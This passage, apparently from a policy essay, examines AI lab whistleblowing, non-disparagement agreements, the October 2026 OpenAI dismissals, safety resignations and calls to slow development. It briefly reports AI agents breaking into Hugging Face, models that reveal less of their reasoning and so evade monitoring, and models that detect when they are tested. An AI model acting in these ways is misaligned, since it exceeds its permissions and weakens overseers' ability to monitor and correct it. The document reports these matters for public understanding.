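Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then confirmed much of the allegation. Anthropic's standard severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. The company began removing them on June 1, two weeks after Piper's first article about OpenAI and before the public allegation, but announced the change only afterwards. McCandlish wrote that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

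Anthropic's terms were less coercive than OpenAI's. Someone who refused to sign at Anthropic gave up the severance on offer, whereas someone who refused at OpenAI could lose money they had already earned. OpenAI also seems to have asked nearly everyone who left to sign, while at least one person left Anthropic without receiving an offer. There is a reasonable argument for some severance terms, since a company that dismisses someone for good reasons may not want to defend its decision in public, and the employee can judge whether the money is worth it. But as one participant in the discussion pointed out, a much narrower agreement would spare the company that public defense. It could cover only complaints about the dismissal, and leave the person free to say they had signed it and to criticize the company's later conduct.

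The secrecy is harder to justify, especially at a company that presents itself as accountable to its staff. McCandlish acknowledged the agreements only after an outsider with private information exposed them. Since then, Anthropic has adopted the clearest policy of any major lab. In the January 2026 AI Safety Index, which compares developers' safety practices, Anthropic alone received full marks for stating that its agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. According to AIWI, OpenAI and Google each scored 7 out of 10, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero. But at the time, only OpenAI among these developers had published its full whistleblowing policy.

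### The October 2026 dismissals

These reforms mostly concerned people who had left. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had been outspoken while working there. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why.

All three had campaigned to keep AI models easy to monitor. Current models write out much of their reasoning, which people can read for signs of misbehavior. By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer and write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with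 Greenblatt. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Greenblatt was helping with that investigation.

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, an article from The Wall Street Journal, reports that security staff then called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

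| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

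In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given him its reason for dismissing him only verbally and without details. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking the Astra story, which they said had damaged their own efforts to reach an agreement between companies. Greenblatt also denies being the source of the leak. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the company to remove her access, but the IT department didn't.

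OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it generally kept employment matters private. The company told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself the problem.

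OpenAI's public account partly conflicts with what the researchers say they heard in private. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect this to the researchers' communication with METR. Korbak says his communication with METR was the only reason OpenAI gave him. Both accounts could be true if he misunderstood a short meeting, or if OpenAI had other reasons it didn't share with him.

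Nobody outside the company can settle the dispute on this evidence. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and an employer looking for a leak has reason to be suspicious of disappearing messages to an outsider. But many people who care about security routinely use disappearing messages, and the company hasn't publicly identified any secret the three gave away. OpenAI had tolerated their criticism for some time. Korbak once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This earlier tolerance could mean that OpenAI didn't mind criticism and dismissed him for something else, or that it had since become less tolerant.

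The dismissals may also have been less deliberate than either side suggests. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni wrote on X that part of him hoped the cause was just a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. The researchers' close contact with outside safety groups could have made them suspects even if nobody set out to punish them for it.

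The dismissals can discourage other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. If a company doesn't state clearly what someone did wrong, their colleagues don't know what to avoid, and cautious ones may avoid everything the dismissed person did, including speaking frankly to auditors. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but employees with those fears are unlikely to confirm them in public.

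The dismissals also resemble that of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi suggests that OpenAI may have learned from that case to say less, because the specific reason it gave Aschenbrenner made the company look worse. He accepts that there can be good legal and ethical reasons to say little about an employee.

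OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included continuing to work with outside auditors and keeping models easy to monitor. Zvi notes that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and thinks a better test is whether it adopts clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, which the letter also requested. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on October 29 what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They wanted answers by November 13 and a promise not to dismiss people who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

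### What the law protects

Employers in most of the United States can dismiss people without giving a reason, unless a law forbids the motive. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissing people for some kinds of speech, but most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous AI system may not be illegal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even when nobody has broken a law, but it applies only to government employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe this gap in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and name New York as the exception among the states.

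California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, protects employees who report dangers that aren't otherwise illegal, but only if the possible harm is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much this leaves out. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, says that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If those employees had gone to the authorities, they would have needed to argue that poor monitoring could lead to a catastrophe. That may be a reasonable belief, but the break-in fell far short of the threshold. Few employees would want to risk their careers on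 that argument.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made it harder for companies to use contracts to stop people from reporting possible securities violations. The SEC can also pay people whose information leads to a successful case. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had illegally discouraged such reports. AIWI has found no public sign that the agency acted on the complaint. OpenAI's published policy now tells employees they have the right to report to government agencies, including the SEC.

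These rules help only if the danger is connected to a possible securities violation, such as misleading investors. An employee who knows a model is unsafe may have no case if the company has told investors nothing false about it. The rules may become more useful as labs go public, because staff can compare any safety practices a lab describes in its stock-market filings with what they see at work.

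The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would do more than any other bill to close the gap. It would extend the "substantial and specific" danger standard to people who work for AI companies. They would need a reasonable belief that the danger existed, but wouldn't have to show that anyone had broken a law. AIWI adds that the bill would make restrictive non-disclosure agreements unenforceable, let people take their cases to federal court despite private arbitration clauses, and entitle those who win to double back pay.

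Congress has not passed Grassley's AI whistleblower bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley tried to fast-track his own bill in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections. If Grassley's bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

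Other federal proposals could weaken existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House package would replace state safety laws for advanced AI, including California's, with federal rules. The draft it came from had its own whistleblower provisions, so employees might gain or lose protection depending on which parts Congress passed and whether they displaced the protections in SB 53.

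Even Grassley's bill might not have helped the three researchers. Much of what they describe was everyday collaboration with outside experts, which a court might not treat as a report of danger. An employee would also have to prove that retaliation was the reason for her dismissal, which is difficult. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination.

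### Why silence from former staff misleads outsiders

If former employees are free to talk and none complains, that is some evidence that a lab has no serious problem. A secret non-disparagement agreement makes the lack of complaints much weaker evidence, without outsiders noticing. The example below uses invented numbers to show how large this effect can be.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has a serious safety problem that its former staff know about. Ten people have left. If the problem exists, each of them has a 20% chance of speaking out, independently of the others, and if it doesn't exist, none of them will complain. The chance that all ten stay silent despite a problem is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. After hearing nothing, the outsider should therefore put the probability of a problem at

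(0.5 × 0.11) / (0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 10%.

Now suppose all ten have signed an agreement that reduces each person's chance of speaking to 1%. Even if the problem existed, there would be about a 90% chance that nobody spoke, so the estimated probability of a problem should be about 47%, hardly lower than at the start. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will still estimate 10%. If the agreement were public, outsiders would at least know to give the silence little weight.

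Real employees talk to each other and have the same reasons for keeping quiet, so ten people's silence is weaker evidence than ten independent decisions would be. Silence is therefore less reassuring than in the example, even without a contract.

Scholl and his co-author found that some of the former OpenAI staff on their list worked at government AI safety institutes and independent evaluators. They doubted that anyone could properly assess or regulate AI companies while legally bound not to criticize a leading lab. One commenter replied that people in these jobs usually avoid criticizing companies in public anyway, so as not to seem partisan, and that the agreements probably didn't affect their official work. But the agreements gave them another reason to stay silent, and the people relying on their judgment had no way of knowing about it.

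Barnes's experience suggests that a contract can influence people even if no court would enforce it. She had signed OpenAI's release, which lawyers later told her was probably unenforceable. She had never worried about the financial penalties and assumed she could still make reasonable, factual criticisms. But she thought signing had probably affected her, because she wanted labs to see her as someone who kept her agreements and could be trusted with confidential information.

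Scholl and his co-author asked former employees who weren't under such agreements to say so publicly. They took the idea from companies that post a notice saying they have never received a secret government order for customer data, and remove it if they do. If enough former employees said they were free to criticize OpenAI, outsiders could suspect that those who said nothing weren't free to. Besides Kokotajlo, those who answered included Hubinger, who had never been under the agreement, and Barnes, whom OpenAI had recently released from it.

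Such declarations can't reveal all the other reasons people stay quiet. Barnes listed several that don't depend on a non-disparagement agreement. A lab can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, apply its confidentiality rules to them more strictly, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. Many researchers also prefer to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. She also supported an idea she credited to Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI employee. Labs would mark certain public statements, and employees could anonymously attach public caveats or corrections to them. Barnes thought this would suit commitments such as a promise to pause development at a certain point. An employee who knew a lab was breaking its promise could say so without becoming a public critic.

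## What happens when employees leave over safety?

Employees who find no safe or useful way to object from inside a lab can leave. Some leave quietly, some explain their reasons publicly, and others join or start a competitor. The lab loses their work in every case, but each kind of departure puts pressure on different people.

When an employee leaves quietly, hardly anyone outside the lab knows that safety was the reason. Managers may change course if they needed the person or fear that colleagues will follow, but they may also be glad to lose a critic. A public resignation can influence lawmakers, journalists and possible recruits, who are more likely to believe someone who gave up money or status. Moving to a rival strengthens one lab at the expense of another, and founding a new lab adds a competitor. Either move can make AI safer if the new lab is more careful, but it can also speed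 up the race to develop AI.

Research on government suggests that people protest more readily when they have another job to go to. *Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, compares senior American officials, who usually left quietly even when they objected to a policy, with British ministers, who more often gave their reasons. A British minister who resigns still has a seat in Parliament and may return to office. Well-known AI researchers are in a similar position, because other labs and nonprofits want to hire them.

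### Anthropic as an exit from OpenAI

Anthropic's founders made the most consequential departure from an AI lab so far when they left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than leaving it to less careful developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a second aim, which was to prove that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that AI companies would start to compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top".

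There is some evidence that leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic worked. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks resembling Anthropic's scaling policy, although some might have done so anyway because of government pressure. In 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because of the cyberattacks it could enable (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). But when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI and Google signed their own deals.

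The new lab also gave later dissenters somewhere to go. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's cofounders, both joined it in 2024. With a second safety-minded employer available, safety researchers at OpenAI can more credibly threaten to leave.

The case against Anthropic's founders starts with their premise that powerful AI was coming regardless of what they did. By building a second lab that could produce it, they helped determine whether it would come and how soon. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is now winning the race it warns about, and that it was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticizes Amodei for affirming a commitment to racing on the grounds that others will go ahead anyway. Anthropic's rivals can use the same argument, citing Anthropic as one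 of the labs that will go ahead.

*OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, probably because the company was using AI to automate the work. METR's plausible range ran from a 30% speedup to a tripling. Kahn adds that people in AI safety increasingly see Anthropic as reckless.

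Both cases can be right, since a company can spread better safety practices while making everyone hurry. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic had a public chatbot, so there would have been a commercial race without Anthropic. But by September 2026 these two companies dominated the frontier, according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If he is right, OpenAI might have had a long lead without Anthropic and could have used it to slow down, though its handling of the Superalignment pledge gives little reason to think it would have. The improvements in safety practice are easier to document than the harm from the extra competition. That harm would still outweigh the improvements if the competition has taken away much of the time available to make advanced AI safe, and nobody has measured how much it has taken.

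### OpenAI after the departures of 2024

Leike and Sutskever were the best-known safety researchers to leave OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever founded his own company to work on safe AI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that by August, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months.

Miles Brundage followed in October, after more than six years at OpenAI. He led the AGI Readiness team, which worked on policies to prepare OpenAI and the world for AI that could match human abilities. He complained that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish, and expected people to take his warnings more seriously once he was outside the industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for such AI. But he directed most of his criticism at AI companies in general, thanked Altman for comments on a draft,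 and thought people should still work at OpenAI if they took their influence on its culture seriously.

OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models. A researcher who attacks the company when leaving is unlikely to get such an offer. Brundage hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

OpenAI's later conduct gives little sign that the departures changed its direction. When Brundage left, it broke up his team and moved the members elsewhere. In 2024 it had created a seven-person team to keep its work true to its founding mission. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that OpenAI dissolved this team in February 2026 and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". Counting Superalignment, OpenAI had broken up three teams concerned with the long-term effects of advanced AI in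 less than two years. Achiam said his team's research was coming to an end, and a company may have good reasons to spread such people across its other teams. But dissolving a team also removes the leader who could ask for computing power on its behalf, as Sutskever once did.

OpenAI reformed its exit papers in May 2024, after Kokotajlo's dispute over his equity and the press coverage that followed. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, to its nonprofit's board. He said the same week that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). The appointment is a real concession to people with his views, but it came more than two years after Leike resigned, and much else happened in between.

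### Two letters of resignation in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI in the same week of February 2026. Sharma, a senior safety researcher, posted a two-page letter warning that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only AI. He felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most and planned to study poetry. He named no decision that Anthropic should have made differently, so the company had nothing specific to answer or correct.

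Hitzig was far more specific. In a *New York Times* op-ed, she said she left because of the arrival of advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree, and that advertising revenue would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Her resignation came too late to stop the rollout, but outsiders can check whether the company keeps that promise. If OpenAI breaks it, her warning will be good evidence that the company could have foreseen the problem.

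### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon reached a much larger audience when he announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on September 8, 2026. He wrote that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that could improve itself. He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reports that he wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private. Nolan reported his view that OpenAI staff hadn't taken the stakes to heart.

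He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its promises, and he told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. But he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also said there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Models had become harder to monitor, and he said they now routinely detected when somebody was testing them.

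Coxon's complaint was therefore mostly about the race, not drift. Restoring Anthropic's old scaling policy would have addressed only part of his complaint. He had worked there for just four months, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. That he saw no safety compromise is therefore only modest evidence that there was none.

Journalists criticized Coxon for giving so little detail. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) noted that he provided no documents, identified no dangerous project that a company could shut down, and proposed no law. She quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle because he hadn't revealed any private information about either company's practices. Confidentiality agreements could explain some of the vagueness, but Coxon's statement to Axios suggests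 that he had no misconduct to report, at least at Anthropic. Forlini still saw some value in the post, partly because other researchers might now feel able to voice discomfort without proving wrongdoing.

### What he gave up and what he kept

Anthropic's employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months. Coxon left two months short of that, when the company was about to go public, and received none. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, so even a small stake might have been worth a lot. Coxon still probably gave up less than Kokotajlo was prepared to, since Kokotajlo risked shares that he had already earned and that made up most of his family's wealth.

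Coxon did keep the shares he had earned at OpenAI. At a Stanford event in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether they undermined his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon called the shares "blood money", admitted that giving them up would strengthen his moral position, and said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. After people ridiculed him on social media, he pledged the shares' full value to AI safety organizations. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) notes that he didn't name the recipients. He hasn't disclosed what the shares are worth either.

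His shares don't give much reason to doubt his warning, though they made it easy for critics to accuse him of hypocrisy. Someone who owns part of OpenAI stands to lose money if the public turns against AI companies or governments slow them down. He might gain if his criticism hurt Anthropic alone, but he attacked both companies. His pledge removes the personal benefit but creates a different conflict of interest, because the safety groups he chooses will receive more money if OpenAI prospers.

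At Stanford he also admitted that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have had more effect by staying and switching from making models more capable to doing safety research, and he didn't rule out going back.

### Colleagues who stayed and colleagues who left

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views on X within two days. That is a count of views, not people, but it far exceeds the attention safety researchers usually get. Forlini thinks the message spread partly because Evan Hubinger agreed with it so quickly. Hubinger and Samuel Marks had authority that Coxon lacked, since they led safety teams at Anthropic and could speak about the state of the research. According to Nolan, Marks said researchers could nudge AI systems toward better behavior but had no reliable way to align them.

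Hubinger and Marks could give this support without resigning, and staying made it more credible because nobody could dismiss them as former employees with a grudge. They also partly defended their employer. Marks blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors, and Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. But without Coxon's resignation, they might not have had an occasion to say this to so many people. The episode suggests that exit and voice can strengthen each other when somebody leaves and respected colleagues confirm the account from inside.

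By that Thursday, two other safety researchers, Joe Benton at Anthropic and Josh Engels at Google, had also said they were quitting. Engels told NBC News that there were "no adults in the room", according to Mint. Both may have already planned to leave, but the timing of their announcements at least kept the story in the news.

### The September calls for a slowdown

On September 12, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable, so that work on safety could keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* sets out his plan:

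1. Every leading AI company gives independent evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess models during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where feasible, despite the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei promised evaluators permanent, employee-level access in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reproduces. He explained that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training, so the commitment was narrower than the title of his essay might suggest.

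Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a span of nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Amodei could get this response partly because Anthropic was a leading competitor. OpenAI would have had less reason to match a promise from a small nonprofit. This is perhaps the best example so far of the "race to the top" that Anthropic's founders hoped to start. However, Anthropic gave up much less by making the promise than it would have by slowing down alone.

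The second and third steps immediately met problems. The Business Times noted that antitrust authorities might not let competitors coordinate their pace of development. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. Karpf doubted that an industry racing for profit should police itself at all.

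### What the labs had done by December

OpenAI moved some way toward its promise. By mid-November it had announced what Zvi called "somewhat embedded evaluators". In a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken toward them.

METR's study of research at Anthropic shows how much a company can still withhold. Kahn reports that Anthropic did not let METR examine how it split computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR also had to leave Anthropic's assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms out of the public version. The restriction on computing power is especially telling because outsiders needed that kind of information to check OpenAI's 20% pledge. A new employee might not see such figures either, but without them an evaluator can't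 tell whether a lab is giving safety research time to catch up with capabilities.

The labs did not visibly slow down. In November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models on the market, and Anthropic had a stronger unreleased one, which its mathematician Levent Alpöge used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Kahn wrote on November 24 that the industry still had no agreement on how to slow down and no way to enforce one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just proposed a new method, so at least some senior people were still looking for one.

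### The response from government

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but including a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action in the days after Coxon's post. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) found that they wanted very different things. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Others proposed a special committee, which could study AI but would not itself restrict companies.

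Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centers. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. But one senior Democrat told Solender that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

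The White House preferred a voluntary approach. In September, large companies agreed to police themselves, a promise that was supposed to be "morally binding", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The agreement encouraged them to monitor models during training, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent committee to receive reports. These measures are sensible, but a company that ignored them would face no legal penalty.

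Coxon himself had recommended something similar. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on September 13, he said Congress should let the labs regulate themselves while it worked on longer-term rules, because he believed their leaders sincerely wanted to slow down. By November he had changed his mind and thought that only political action would slow the companies. At Stanford he said they paid "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees wouldn't leave en masse. He also told the news agency AFP, in an interview that The Standard published, that Anthropic should refuse to let AI build its own successors.

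He had a more direct opportunity in New York City. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited him to testify on October 5 about a package of AI bills. One bill would give whistleblowers a share of any penalties the city recovered from AI companies. Another would require outside validation of some systems before companies could use them in the city. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them.

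### How much did Coxon change?

Much of what happened in September had started earlier. AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face in July, and more than 1,300 lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The table separates responses that came before Coxon's resignation from those that came after.

| Type of response | Before September 8 | After September 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls from lab leaders | Anthropic in June, Altman in July, Pachocki two days before Coxon's post | Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis |
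| Action by the labs | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated security incidents | Both promised outside evaluators employee-like access |
| Federal government | Voluntary security reviews of new models | Voluntary agreement on self-policing, new proposals in Congress |

Coxon can't take credit for anything in the middle column. Nolan links the pauses in training partly to growing concern among employees, so the petition may have helped bring them about. But the pauses were limited, and OpenAI started training a much stronger model on August 28.

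Coxon probably had only a modest effect on the lab leaders' September statements. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face break-in. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. Anthropic also seems unlikely to have designed a plan to admit permanent outside evaluators in only four days. Coxon may have hastened the announcement, and he surely made more people pay attention to it. Executives have a reason not to credit a former employee who accused them of gambling with lives, so their silence about him is only weak evidence that he didn't influence them.

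The evidence for his influence on politicians is better. Solender traces the frenzy in Congress directly to his post, and Menin asked for his testimony by name. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). But Lieu's bill existed before the post, which Lieu called "exhibit number 739" in favor of passing it. Representative Lori Trahan mentioned the resignations and the escaped AI models in the same sentence.

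The break-in and the resignation depended on each other, so the credit can't be neatly divided between them. Forlini thinks the break-in gave the public a concrete example of AI acting on its own, which Coxon's post lacked. The post added a human story and a simple message to a technical incident. Forlini thinks the post may have been the first AI warning to reach the mainstream, even though the petition had far more signatories, including several lab leaders. A lone resignation in a quieter year would probably have had much less effect, as Sharma's did in February.

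Congress may still act. Many Democrats told Solender that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and they have since won both chambers. If they pass a law, Coxon can more credibly claim to have influenced policy than he could in December, when the main results were voluntary promises.

### Who is left?

A resignation that helps inform the public can still make the lab less cautious if, as Hirschman feared, the most worried employees leave first.

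An example with invented numbers shows how this could build up. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 300 of them are especially worried about safety. Each year 20% of the worried employees leave, compared with 10% of the others. The lab replaces everyone, and 30% of the new recruits are worried. If w is the number of worried employees this year, next year's number is

0.8w + 0.3[0.2w + 0.1(1,000 − w)].

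The first term counts the worried employees who stay, and the second counts the worried recruits. The total number of worried employees falls from 300 to 279 after one year and 225 after five, and eventually settles at about 176. The kind of people the lab recruits can matter as much as departures. If the departures also damage the lab's reputation, so that only 15% of recruits are worried, the total falls to about 160 after five years and eventually to about 81.

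Data are scarce, and the best figure is that OpenAI had lost about half of its safety-focused staff by August 2024. That can't establish a selection effect without a comparable figure for other staff, because AI companies lose many people for ordinary reasons. Half of xAI's founders, for example, had left by February 2026, and the two who left that month posted friendly farewells. OpenAI also hired new safety researchers. Korbak, Balesni and Wang spoke out in 2026, which shows that the earlier departures hadn't removed every critic.

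Some evidence suggests that worried people have sorted themselves between companies. At first, Anthropic's employees signed the July petition at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, though Anthropic's management supported it from the start, which could have encouraged signatures there. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers better, but that is one person's impression. People who move from OpenAI to Anthropic may make OpenAI's workforce less cautious and Anthropic's more cautious without changing the number of cautious people across the two.

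Sorting the most worried employees into the more cautious lab would be good for safety if that lab behaved much more carefully and others copied it. It would be bad if the less cautious lab set the pace, because that lab would have lost the employees most likely to object. Anthropic's record also casts doubt on how far a worried workforce can restrain a company, since its staff may be the most worried in the industry and its research has still accelerated.

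The effect probably depends on which jobs people leave. Safety researchers are a small part of any large lab's workforce, so their departure barely changes average opinion there, but it may remove most of the people who know how to test for danger. Worried pretraining engineers are harder to notice, but they can object while a model is still in development and the company needs their cooperation. When someone like Coxon leaves, the lab loses a little speed and a person who could have refused to work on a particular training run. Labs could help show how large these losses are by publishing turnover for safety staff alongside turnover for researchers of similar seniority on other teams.

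## What influence have donors and mission-minded investors had?

Employees can stop working at any time, but a funder may hand over all the money early and have nothing left to withhold when the lab changes course. Elon Musk and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy each gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years and gained a voice on its board, but neither still had one when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

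### A $30 million partnership

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefits to come from this partnership, not from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend, and for analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI could create.

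OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped that working closely with a leading lab would make safety research more respectable.

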